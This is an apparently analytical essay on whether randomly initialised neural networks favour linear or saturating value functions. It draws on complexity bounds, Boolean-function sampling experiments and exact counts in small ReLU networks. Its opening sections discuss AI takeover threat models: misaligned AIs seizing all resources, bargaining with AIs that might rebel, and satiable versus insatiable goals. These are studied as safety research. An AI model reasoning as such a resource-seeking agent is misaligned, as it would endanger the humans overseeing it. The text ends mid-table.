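# Do neural networks favour linear or saturating value functions? Measuring simplicity by prior mass

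## Linear and saturating values, and two ways to measure their simplicity

A value function u(x) gives how much an agent values having an amount x of something. Economists call it a utility function. (Researchers in reinforcement learning use "value function" differently, to mean an expected future reward.) The function's shape at large x determines how the agent treats large quantities of resources, so writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued about which shape an AI system is likely to end up with. Part of that argument is about simplicity. Neural networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions, and some researchers hold that the probability of training producing a given function is roughly proportional to how often random weights produce it. If they are right, training is more likely to produce the simpler shape, other things being equal.

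An agent with a linear value function might value x paperclips at u = x, so the millionth paperclip adds as much value as the first. Under a saturating value function, further units add almost nothing beyond some amount. One example is u = min(x, c), the smaller of x and a ceiling c, where each paperclip adds one unit of value until the agent has c of them, and further paperclips add nothing. Under u = log(1 + x), each paperclip adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns, but the total still grows without limit. With natural logarithms, it reaches 10 at about 22,000 paperclips and 20 at about 485 million.

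A saturating curve need not have a corner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs the economic gains from advanced AI against the chance of human extinction, uses a family of curves standard in economics, u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where C is consumption and θ sets how sharply the curve bends. At θ = 0 the formula gives a straight line, and as θ approaches 1 it becomes the logarithm. The curve has no ceiling when θ is 1 or less, but for any θ above 1 it stays below 1/(θ − 1). With θ = 2, for example, it is 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1. In the paper's calculation, enormous gains in consumption are much more likely to outweigh the risk of extinction when θ is 1 or less.

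The difference is clearest in gambles. Suppose an agent ranks gambles by their average value and is offered a 50% chance of a very large number of paperclips and a 50% chance of none. The table gives the smallest guaranteed number of paperclips it would accept instead.

| Value function | In place of a half-chance of 10^6 | In place of a half-chance of 10^12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u = x | 500,000 | 500 billion |
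| u = min(x, 100) | 50 | 50 |
| u = log(1 + x) | 999 | 999,999 |

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill build a safety proposal on this difference in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine a misaligned AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its value function is linear in resources, it will cooperate only if offered at least half the universe. If its value function is instead u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars, a much smaller offer is enough, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. It prefers the promise if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) exceeds 0.50, which happens when w exceeds 100 × ln 51, or about $393.

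### Whether a ceiling makes an agent stop

A ceiling on value does not by itself limit what an agent does. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants only for one particular car to be red. After painting the car, the AI can still spend energy on becoming more certain that the car is red and on defending it against anyone who might repaint it. An agent with u = min(x, c) likewise has reason to keep acting whenever it is less than certain that it has c paperclips and will keep them. In the paper behind the Future of Life Institute's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had earlier defended the broader claim that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize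 all available resources".

A saturating agent has a small incentive to chase certainty, but risk can outweigh it. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its c paperclips can gain at most a thousandth of its maximum utility by seizing everything else, so a 1% chance of losing everything in the attempt is enough to deter it. A linear agent would take the same 1% risk to win a thousand times what it has now. Thornley and MacAskill argue that, under their proposal, some deal is possible as long as the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. They grant that this condition fails for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success, so the objection still applies to such an AI.

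Yudkowsky and Soares give a second argument for the same conclusion. An AI will probably have many goals, and adding a satiable goal to an insatiable one leaves the total insatiable. The insatiable part can matter little when the stakes are small and still dominate when they are large. For example, suppose an agent has utility u = min(x, 100) + 0.001x, so that a paperclip beyond the hundredth is worth about a thousandth of an earlier one. This agent would trade a 50% chance of 10,000 paperclips for a guaranteed 55, much like the saturating agent. But it would want a guaranteed 450,000 in exchange for a 50% chance of a million, nearly as many as the linear agent would want.

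*Can we just make it lazy?*, another of the book's supplements, adds that an AI that is content with "good enough" is not stable, since it might build a harder-working successor or turn itself into one. The curve min(x, c) leaves that possibility open, because the agent is indifferent between a plan that yields c paperclips and one that yields a billion times c. An agent with Thornley and MacAskill's exponential curve is never quite indifferent, and they think it would probably keep preferences of that form after reflecting on them.

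### Whether simple goals are open-ended

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the separate question of which shape is simpler in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also a supplement to the book. They call pushing reality in one direction a "simpler and more stable deep structure for planning" than pushing a little and then stopping. On their account, the stopping version requires the agent's machinery to encode several further conditions: do not push too much, do not build anything else that pushes harder, and do not go to great lengths to push by exactly the right amount. Limits on scope also lengthen a goal's description. Unlike a goal of making paperclips, a goal of filling this room with them needs a definition of the room.

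They base the claim on their reading of past research rather than on a count. The claim also covers more than the shape of a curve. The function min(x, c) meets only the first of their three conditions, so finding that it is simple would not show that robust laziness is simple. Their argument from many goals relies on complexity instead, since they expect messier and more complicated goals to be more likely to include one that nothing satisfies. Measuring simplicity can therefore test the first argument but does not affect the second.

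The forum post *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* argues that training on bounded tasks is very unlikely to produce a system with an unbounded internal objective, because the objective would have to persist beyond the training episode, outperform simpler rules of thumb, and survive any penalty for wasted computation. The post also notes that current models stop when they have finished a task, rather than working to reduce their remaining uncertainty. One commenter replied that they stop because they handle long contexts poorly, and that the same values in a more capable system would produce maximising behaviour. Another argued that exact indifference needs special explanation, because a mind choosing between two outcomes will usually have some reason to lean one way. In terms of curves, exact indifference is a slope of exactly zero beyond c, which is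 one possibility among infinitely many, and even a slope of 0.001 is enough to change what the agent does when the stakes are high. The behaviour of current models doesn't show which curve they have, because a system that stops after a small task could have any of the three at quantities nobody has offered it.

Saturating values do occur. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a comparison with hunger, which humans got from natural selection and can now satisfy fairly cheaply. So at least one powerful selection process has produced a value that levels off, although the body limits how much food a person can use and there is no such limit for paperclips. Redwood sees nothing intrinsically dangerous in an AI with unintended preferences of this kind, only in incentives that make escaping the developer's control the best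 way to satisfy them. Thornley and MacAskill describe aversion to risk in resources as a broad target for training and an easy one to reward accurately. Their claim is about what developers could train for deliberately, so linear values could still be the default.

The linear function u = x may also be less simple than it looks, because a linear agent needs an additional rule to choose between some gambles. For example, a gamble might give 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each outcome adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and a linear agent can't choose between two gambles of this sort by comparing their averages. An agent with a bounded value function doesn't need the additional rule, because its average value for any gamble is finite.

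### Counting by hand

The most direct way to compare the curves is to write each one as briefly as possible and count the bits. The count in a chosen language is the curve's description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No procedure finds K(f) for every f, but for three curves this short, a small invented language gives a good idea of it. The language has sixteen symbols, so each takes four bits: x, +, ×, min, log, the ten digits, and E, where E 6 stands for 10^6. Operations come before their arguments, so the language needs no brackets.

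| Value function | Program | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| u = x | x | 4 |
| u = min(x, 10^6) | min x E 6 | 16 |
| u = log(1 + x) | log + 1 x | 16 |

The saturating curve needs one more operation and one more constant than the line, which here adds 12 bits. A common convention gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so the line gets 2^12, or 4,096, times the weight of this particular saturating curve. The ceiling takes few bits to write because 10^6 is a round number. Most whole numbers below a million need close to 20 bits in any code, since there are too few shorter strings to give each number its own.

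Those odds are for a single ceiling, but an agent is saturating whether its values level off at 7 or at a million. Each of the nine programs from min x 1 to min x 9 is 8 bits longer than x, so the odds favour x by 256 to 1 over each program, but by only about 28 to 1 over all nine combined.

A different language can reverse the order. Suppose the language caps every result at 10^6 unless the program begins with a symbol that removes the cap. Then the program x computes min(x, 10^6), and the straight line takes one more symbol. Some signal-processing chips have a similar cap. They use saturating arithmetic, in which a sum too large to store is set to the largest number the chip can hold. Or suppose the language's only built-in curve is the economists' formula. Then a single digit selects the line (θ = 0), the logarithm (θ = 1, taken as a limit) or a saturating curve (θ = 2), so all three programs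 are equally long.

By a standard theorem, moving from one programming language to another changes K(f) by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant hardly matters for long and complicated objects. Here, though, the gap is only three symbols, far shorter than most translators, so the theorem does not settle which function is simpler. There is also no neutral language to appeal to. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, examines the best-known attempt to base a universal starting point for learning on computability, and concludes that it fails. Part of his case is a short argument that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence, because given any such method, one can compute a sequence in which the method gave every bit a probability of a half or less.

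### Networks, weights and prior mass

Whether linear or saturating values are simpler may depend on the language used to describe them. If so, the relevant language is the one that encodes a trained system's values, which for current AI systems is a neural network.

A neural network is made of many units that each do the same kind of small calculation. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and one more weight, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Two common choices are ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative input and a straight line for positive input, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. A large network has billions of weights. Training usually starts from random weights and uses stochastic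 gradient descent (SGD), which measures the error on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with another batch.

The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function the network computes with those weights. It typically assigns the same function to many settings. For example, a single unit without the added number computes f(x) = v × max(0, w × x). If v and w can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are nine settings. Seven of them output zero for every amount x of zero or more, namely the six where w is −1 or 0 and the one where w = 1 and v = 0. The other two have w = 1, and give f(x) = x when v = 1 and f(x) = −x when v = −1.

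The prior mass of a function, P(f), is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it. If all nine settings are equally likely, the zero function has prior mass 7/9 and the line x has 1/9. In a real network the weights vary continuously, and the probability of producing exactly f is usually zero, so P(f) has to include every setting whose output stays within a stated tolerance of f over a stated range of x. P(f) also depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

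Prior mass and description length can be converted into each other. Given any list of probabilities, one can assign each item a string of bits so that no string is the beginning of another and an item with probability P gets −log2 P bits, rounded up to a whole number. Likely items therefore get short strings. In the nine-setting example, the zero function takes 0.36 bits before rounding and the line takes 3.17. So −log2 P(f) is itself a code length, in a code defined by the network's architecture and the distribution of its weights.

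A result in Sterkenburg's chapter gives this length a practical meaning. It concerns a learner that gives each of many hypotheses a starting weight and predicts by their weighted average. Hypothesis i, with weight w(i), contributes w(i) times its own probability for the data, so the mixture's probability for the data is at least that large. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log w(i), however long the data sequence is. For a hypothesis with a starting weight of 1/4,096, the excess is at most 12 bits, which is also the difference in length between min(x, 10^6) and x in the invented language.

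If random weights produce a straight line 1,024 times as often as a saturating curve, the line is 10 bits shorter in the network's language. If they produce the line less often than the curve, the line is longer, regardless of the count on paper. Either result is possible in principle, since every tanh unit levels off, much like the language that clips its results, while ReLU has no upper limit. From here on, a curve is "simple for the network" if it has high prior mass. Experiments with random weights have found a strong general bias towards simple functions, but whether SGD preserves that bias is a separate empirical question.

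## What random sampling of network weights has shown

Most of the evidence that random networks favour simple functions comes from experiments on Boolean functions, which take a list of zeros and ones and return a single zero or one. For a given number of inputs there are finitely many such functions, so an experimenter can count how often each one appears. With seven inputs there are 2^7 = 128 possible lists, so 128 bits, one for the output on each list, completely describe a function. This gives 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

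Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, used a network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, about 2,000 weights in all. They drew the weights at random, ran the network on all 128 possible binary inputs and recorded the string of outputs. They repeated this 10^7 times for most of the weight distributions they tried and 10^10 times for one. The fraction of draws that gave a particular string is an estimate of the prior mass of the function it represents. Some strings appeared repeatedly. If the network produced all functions equally often, the chance of seeing any string twice in 10^10 draws would be less than 1 in 10^18.

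The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). By this rule, the most common function makes up about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth about 0.01%. The rule has no adjustable constants, and extending it to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities spanning about 39 orders of magnitude. The experiment covers only about eight of these, because a sample of 10^10 draws cannot show a frequency below 10^−10, and the rest is extrapolation. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve of frequency against rank.

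Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted each function's frequency against a complexity score to find out which functions were common. The score is based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard way to shorten files by finding repetition. The method cuts a string into words from left to right, starting a new word whenever it can no longer copy from what came before. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 bits. Strings of all zeros or all ones score 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101… needs three words (0, then 1, then one long copy), so it scores 21, and irregular strings score higher because they need many more words.

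Every function that appeared often had a low complexity score. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured complexity by the number of operations in a function's smallest Boolean formula, and with two measures of how readily the output changes when some inputs flip. They then sampled weights for a larger network of a type used to classify images, recorded its labels for 1,000 images, and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler.

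### An exact result for a single unit

For one very small network, theory gives part of the answer without any sampling. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. They assumed that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weights equally probable. For a perceptron with n inputs, they proved that t, the number of input lists for which the unit outputs 1, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1. The proof holds the sizes of the weights fixed and varies their signs. There are 2^n patterns of signs, all equally likely, and each gives a different t.

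The result is easy to check with two inputs. Suppose w1 is larger in absolute value than w2. If both weights are positive, the unit outputs 1 on the lists 01, 10 and 11, so t = 3. If only w1 is positive, it outputs 1 on 10 and 11, since w1 outweighs w2. If only w2 is positive, it outputs 1 on 01 alone, and if neither is positive, it never outputs 1. The cases where w2 is larger follow by swapping the two weights. When both weights come from the same distribution, the prior masses are as follows.

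| Function | Lists with output 1 | Prior mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always 0 | none | 1/4 |
| x1 or x2 | 01, 10, 11 | 1/4 |
| x1 | 10, 11 | 1/8 |
| x2 | 01, 11 | 1/8 |
| x1 and not x2 | 10 | 1/8 |
| x2 and not x1 | 01 | 1/8 |
| each of the other ten, including "x1 and x2" and "always 1" | | 0 |

Each value of t has the same total probability, but more functions share that probability when t is near the middle of its range. With seven inputs, "always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so its prior mass is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so their average prior mass is 1/896, and the average is far lower when t is near 64. Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs are split between zeros and ones. They proved that adding layers of ReLU units strengthens the bias in very wide networks.

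Entropy does not fully measure simplicity, because the alternating string has the highest possible entropy and is still simple. When Mingard and colleagues compared functions with the same t, they often found that the more probable ones had lower Lempel–Ziv scores. This further bias was weaker when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution than from a normal one. The bias towards low entropy was the same for both, as the theorem requires.

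### Networks that do not favour simple functions

Other networks behave differently. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for networks with various activation functions and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points between −1 and 1. They kept the outputs as real numbers and measured each function's complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to it, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well the list of outputs compresses.

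With ReLU, almost every random network computed a simple function, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply as layers were added or weights were made larger. One reason is that multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 just multiplies its output by 10, so the function keeps its shape. A tanh unit is nearly a straight line for inputs close to zero, but multiplying its weights by 10 can turn that gentle slope into nearly a step. Many layers of these steps can combine into a very intricate pattern.

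Researchers distinguish an ordered and a chaotic regime in deep networks of this kind, according to whether the layers shrink or enlarge small differences between inputs. In the ordered regime, the weights are small and each layer shrinks the difference. At a factor of 0.7 per layer, only about 3% of it remains after ten layers, so similar inputs get nearly identical outputs. The chaotic regime occurs when the weights are large enough for each layer to enlarge small differences. A factor of 1.5 per layer enlarges a small difference about 58-fold over ten layers, and eventually the two signals no longer resemble each other. Neighbouring inputs then get unrelated outputs, so complex functions receive more of the prior mass.

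Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, changed a network's prior by moving it into the chaotic regime, which weakened its bias towards simple functions. Even a strong bias doesn't mean that a network will almost always produce the simplest function. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, describe the bias as an exponential preference that offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity rises. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a prior mass near 2^−K, then every level of complexity has about the same total mass. A large family of slightly complicated curves could therefore have more total prior mass than a single simpler curve.

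Teney and colleagues also tested other components. Widening the layers had no effect. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a fixed overall size, removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised it, though language-model architectures with random weights still produced sequences of low complexity. They also built a network from sine waves, with every frequency weighted equally, and its random functions looked like white noise. They argue that simplicity bias comes from particular components, not from neural networks in general.

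### Where the complexity bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain their results with an inequality that Dingle and colleagues (2018) had derived for maps from inputs to outputs in general. It connects prior mass to Kolmogorov complexity, K(f). Suppose a computer has a description of the network and of the distribution of its weights. It can run through every setting of the weights at some finite precision, add up how often each function appears, and give each function a code word of about −log2 P(f) bits. The description of the network and the code word together identify f, so they amount to a program for f, and the shortest program cannot be longer. This gives

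K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + c,

where c is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the network and the size of its weight space. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Since no procedure computes K(f) in general, researchers replace it with an approximation such as the Lempel–Ziv score and allow two constants to absorb the difference. The usual form of the bound is

P(f) ≤ 2^−(aK(f) + b),

in which K(f) now stands for the approximation. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. In the exact version, a is 1 and b is −c. For the approximate version, Mingard and colleagues give a rough estimate of the slope: the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can produce, divided by the highest complexity among them. For a network that can produce all 2^128 functions of seven inputs, a would be 1 if the most complex function scored 128, and 0.8 if it scored 160.

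The derivation requires a map that is nonlinear, is simple compared with its typical outputs, and has many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. The map also must not mainly produce pseudorandom strings, which look complex to a compression program even when a short rule generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions, though they call the one about pseudorandom strings the least understood. Mingard and colleagues point out that the bound has been proved only for the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when K(f) is large enough. They add that the bound implies that a biased network will favour simple functions, but doesn't explain why a network is biased at all. Their result for the perceptron goes further by proving that the bias exists.

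### Why the bound cannot rank linear and saturating curves

The bound cannot be used to compare the two value functions, because the constant c is too large. A program that specifies the layers, the activation function and the distribution of the weights takes hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language. In the invented language of sixteen symbols, u = x takes 4 bits and u = min(x, 10^6) takes 16. If c is 300, the upper bound on prior mass is 2^296 for the line and 2^284 for the saturating curve. The line has the higher bound, but both are above 1, so neither rules anything out. The derivation assumes that the network is much simpler than the function, but these two functions are much simpler than the network.

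Fitting a and b to data would give lower ceilings, but the comparison would depend heavily on the slope. A gap of 12 bits makes the line's ceiling 4,096 times as high as the saturating curve's if a = 1, about 780 times if a = 0.8, and 64 times if a = 0.5. The approximate measure is also too coarse for gaps this small. With 128-bit strings, the Lempel–Ziv score moves in steps of 3.5, and it misses some differences entirely. For example, if the seven inputs are read as a binary number from 0 to 127, the functions "at least 64" and "at least 57" each give a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and both score 21. But a network needs only the first input to compute "at least 64", while "at least 57" depends on all seven.

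A larger problem is that the bound only limits prior mass from above, even when a, b and K(f) are known exactly. A complex function must have low prior mass, but a simple function can have any prior mass below its ceiling, including zero. For a perceptron with seven inputs, the functions "always 0" and "always 1" have the same Lempel–Ziv score, but "always 0" has a prior mass of 1/128 and "always 1" has none, because a weighted sum of seven zeros is never positive. With two inputs, "x1 or x2" has a prior mass of 1/4 and "x1 and x2" has none, although their formulas are equally long. A regular sawtooth curve is also short to describe, but random weights seldom produce it because it needs many precisely placed kinks.

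Defenders of the upper bound can point to statistical lower bounds, noted by Valle Pérez and colleagues, which show that a randomly sampled output will typically be close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. The reason is that the quantities 2^−K(f) add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Functions whose prior mass is at least 2^k times below the upper bound 2^(−K(f) + c) therefore have a combined mass of at most 2^(c − k). With k = c + 10, that is less than a thousandth, so a random draw will almost certainly land on a function whose prior mass is within a factor of 2^(c + 10) of the upper bound.

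The reply is correct about random draws, but it does not help with a function chosen in advance. Random draws seldom produce a function whose probability is far below its upper bound, so such a function barely affects a statement about typical draws. People single out the straight line and the saturating curve because of what they would mean for an agent's behaviour, and either could be such an exception. The bound therefore cannot show which has more prior mass, so the mass has to be measured or calculated directly.

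### Whether "simple" has a fixed meaning

Some philosophers doubt that these experiments are evidence about Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg points out that every method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every method favours simplicity in some sense. This applies even to a chaotic random network, because a code fitted to it gives the shortest code words to the irregular functions it produces most often. If "simple for the network" just means "high in prior mass", then networks favour simple functions by definition, and a curve's simplicity gives no reason to expect it to have high prior mass.

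The experiments avoid this circularity because they measured complexity with tools not designed around neural networks. The results could have contradicted the hypothesis, and for tanh networks with large weights they did. Sterkenburg accepts that a match between a network's prior and a popular compression method is interesting and possibly significant. But he objects to treating the compression method as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity, since even Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language.

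Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, make a related criticism of attempts to explain why trained networks do well on new data. Classical learning theory has theorems showing that if a class of functions is limited enough in the patterns it can fit, success on the training data probably carries over to new data. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of individual functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that, and they argue that appealing to "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method. A short formula can also belong to an extremely flexible family, as one of their examples, the curves sin(αx), shows. The only adjustable number is α, but it can be chosen to make the curve match any pattern of positive and negative values on suitably placed points, however many there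 are.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis had already answered an earlier argument of Herrmann's that simplicity depends on the choice of encoding. They accept this but reply that whether a learner can succeed also depends on the encoding, so a useful notion of simplicity ought to vary with it. Their example is learning Boolean formulas, which can be written in two standard forms. Finding a formula that fits the data can be computationally intractable if the learner must use the same form as the rule that generated them, but becomes manageable if it may use the other form. They also agree with Herrmann that results about learning algorithms do not show that simpler hypotheses are more credible. In their view, neural networks' bias towards simplicity works because the data people care about happen to be simple, and the open question is why those data are simple.

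The reply defends using a compression measure to predict which functions a network will learn well. It does not show that u = x, which has a short formula, is also simple for a network to express.

### From Boolean functions to value curves

The Boolean experiments also discard most of the information that distinguishes one value curve from another, because they record only whether each output exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 500, u = x and u = min(x, 10^6) give the same string, with zeros until x passes 500 and ones after that. Any other curve that rises through 500 at the same point also gives this string, whether it then levels off, bends gradually or continues in a straight line. A high prior mass for the string would be shared among all these curves in unknown proportions.

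The bias towards low entropy also doesn't show whether networks favour linear or saturating value functions, because entropy in these experiments is measured on outputs after the threshold. A curve that is flat over most of its range gives nearly constant outputs, but a steep line that crosses the threshold near one end of the range also gives mostly ones. In addition, the Boolean network has only 128 possible inputs, whereas a value function has to assign a value to every amount x, including amounts far larger than any the agent has met.

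Teney and colleagues kept real-valued outputs, which removes the threshold problem, but they reported the complexity of random functions rather than the prior mass of particular curves. Their complexity measures do not settle the comparison between linear and saturating functions either. One measure writes a function as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing order, and averages the orders, weighting larger terms more heavily. Using terms up to the eighth order, a straight line from −1 to 1 scores 1, and a saturating curve that follows the same line up to x = 0 and is flat afterwards scores about 1.6, so the line is simpler by this measure.

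Another measure does the same with waves and their frequencies. It treats the interval as one period of a repeating pattern, so the line has to drop from 1 back to −1 at each boundary, and sharp drops require high frequencies. The saturating curve drops only half as far. Over the first eight frequencies, the line scores about 2.9 and the saturating curve about 2.8, which makes the saturating curve slightly simpler by this measure. Teney and colleagues found that their measures agreed closely across random networks, but they disagree on these two curves. Both scores cover only inputs between −1 and 1, so they leave out large values of x.

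## Defining the comparison, with an exact count in a small network

Before drawing random weights, an experimenter has to define linear and saturating value functions by choosing a range of x, a tolerance and a scale for comparing curves. The experimenter also has to choose a distribution for the weights and decide whether the curves must fit training data. Each of these choices can change the odds of drawing a linear function rather than a saturating one.

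### Range, tolerance and scale

For amounts up to 1,000, u = x and u = min(x, 10^6) are the same function, so no experiment on that range can tell them apart. On a range up to 10^9, the second function is flat over 99.9% of the range. The range therefore has to extend well past any ceiling the experiment is meant to detect.

Whether a curve counts as linear depends on how much error is allowed. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) counts the fewest straight pieces a continuous curve needs to stay within a chosen distance of a target over the whole range. By this count, u = x needs one piece and min(x, c) normally needs two. Between 0 and 100, log(1 + x) rises by about 4.6. One piece is enough if the allowed error is a quarter of that rise, but a tenth requires two pieces and a twentieth requires three. The logarithm therefore counts as linear under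 a loose tolerance. So can a saturating curve with a late ceiling, since a straight line can follow min(x, 90) over this range with an error of at most 5% of the total rise.

Scale is a problem because utility has no fixed unit or zero point. An agent that ranks gambles by their average value makes the same choices with u = 2x + 7 as with u = x. But a network outputs particular numbers, and random weights produce some sizes of output more often than others. One solution is to give both curves the same initial slope. On a range from 0 to 100, that means comparing x, which rises to 100, with min(x, 10), which rises to 10. Another is to give them the same total rise by comparing x/100 with min(x/10, 1). Both then go from 0 to 1, but the saturating curve starts ten times as steeply. Matching total rises favours the line more than matching slopes does, because a gentler line needs smaller weights.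 If training data fix the value of small amounts, they also fix the initial slope, so matching slopes is the natural choice. Without such data, neither method is better justified.

### Counting signs in one hidden layer

In one small network, the exact version of the comparison needs no sampling. The network has a single input x and one hidden layer of w ReLU units, so it computes

u(x) = d + v1 × max(0, a1x + b1) + … + vw × max(0, awx + bw).

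Unit i has an input weight ai, a bias bi and an output weight vi. Suppose these are independent, continuously distributed and equally likely to be positive or negative. Then, for x above 0, each unit falls into one of four equally likely cases, depending on the signs of ai and bi.

| Input weight a | Added number b | The unit, as x rises from 0 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | positive | is always on | 1/4 |
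| positive | negative | starts off and turns on | 1/4 |
| negative | positive | starts on and turns off | 1/4 |
| negative | negative | is always off | 1/4 |

The output is exactly linear for all x above 0 only if each unit is either always on or always off over that range. Each unit meets this condition with probability 1/2, so the probability for the whole layer is 2^−w. The output is exactly flat beyond some finite point only if every unit is off when x is large. That requires every input weight to be negative, which also has probability 2^−w. (The slopes of several active units could cancel exactly, but with continuous weights this has probability zero.) The two events are therefore equally likely, each with probability 1 in 1,024 when w = 10.

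They overlap when every unit is always off and the output is constant. This has probability 4^−w, or about 1 in a million for ten units. Leaving out the constant functions removes the same probability from both sides, so the tie remains. The tie depends only on the signs of the weights, not their sizes.

In the invented language of sixteen symbols, min(x, c) always needed more symbols than x, but in this network a single unit is enough for either. A unit that is always on, with a positive output weight, gives a rising straight line. A unit that turns off as x increases, with a negative output weight, gives a line that rises to a corner and then stays flat, which is the shape of min(x, c).

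### Why exact events are the wrong target

A value function for something the agent wants should rise, and the tie breaks once we exclude functions that fall. "Flat beyond some point" includes curves that fall or wobble before levelling off. With two units and normally distributed weights, a rising straight line has probability 12/128, while a curve that never falls and then levels off has a probability between 10/128 and 11/128. Curves with one bend supply 8/128 of this. Curves with two bends have another 8/128 in total, but only between a quarter and three-eighths of that belongs to curves that never fall. The line's lead grows as the network gets wider, because a line needs only one positive slope, while a saturating curve needs one for every piece before the flat part.

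Adding a second hidden layer of ten units reverses the result of the exact count. In a deeper network, the output is flat at large x whenever all the units in any one layer are off there. Each unit in the new layer is independently on or off with equal probability, so the whole layer is off with probability 2^−10. Kogan and colleagues, and Özkan and Hirsch (2026) in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, use the same argument to show that later layers seldom hide a bend made by an earlier one. With two layers of ten, the output is flat beyond some point about once in 512 draws. The output can be a non-constant straight line only if no unit in either layer switches, so the probability of such a line is below 1 in 1,024.

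Neither count is very informative about the curves that matter in practice. In a single layer of 1,000 units, exact flatness has a probability of about 1 in 10^301. But the slope at large x is the sum of about 500 positive and negative contributions, and about 4% of the time they nearly cancel, leaving a slope less than 5% of its typical magnitude, whether positive or negative. Nearly all the curves that end almost flat therefore have hundreds of units still on. Exact linearity is just as strict a condition, since a single unit that changes the slope by a billionth rules a curve out.

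With a tolerance, such curves count, but the prior mass then depends on the tolerance, sometimes enormously. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance of drawing a small trained language model, Pythia 31M, from the distribution that sets its starting weights. They counted a draw as a match if its predictions diverged from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) on average, and estimated the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true probability is higher, because the estimate covers only one region around the trained weights and leaves out distant settings that compute the same function.

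Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff, and their probability estimate fell roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. For a model with 31 million weights, halving the cutoff would divide the probability by about 10^4,700,000. A value curve is far easier to match than a language model's predictions, but its prior mass also shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The ratio of the two curves' masses at the same tolerance is more useful than either mass alone, because it can stay fairly steady while both masses shrink.

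### Where random networks bend

Once approximate matches count, the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs. A unit's kink, the point where it changes the slope of the output, is at x = −b/a. *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks* (Holmes, 2023) calculates where the kinks fall in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, for three weight distributions.

If the input weights and added numbers are all drawn uniformly between −T and T, the share of kinks within distance R of zero is R/2 for R up to 1, and 1 − 1/(2R) for larger R. If they are all drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the share is (2/π) × arctan R. The width of the distribution cancels in both cases because a kink's position depends only on the ratio of its added number to its input weight. The uniform case is common in practice because PyTorch, a widely used neural-network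 library, by default draws both numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 in a layer with one input.

| Distance from zero | Kinks further out, uniform weights | Kinks further out, normal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
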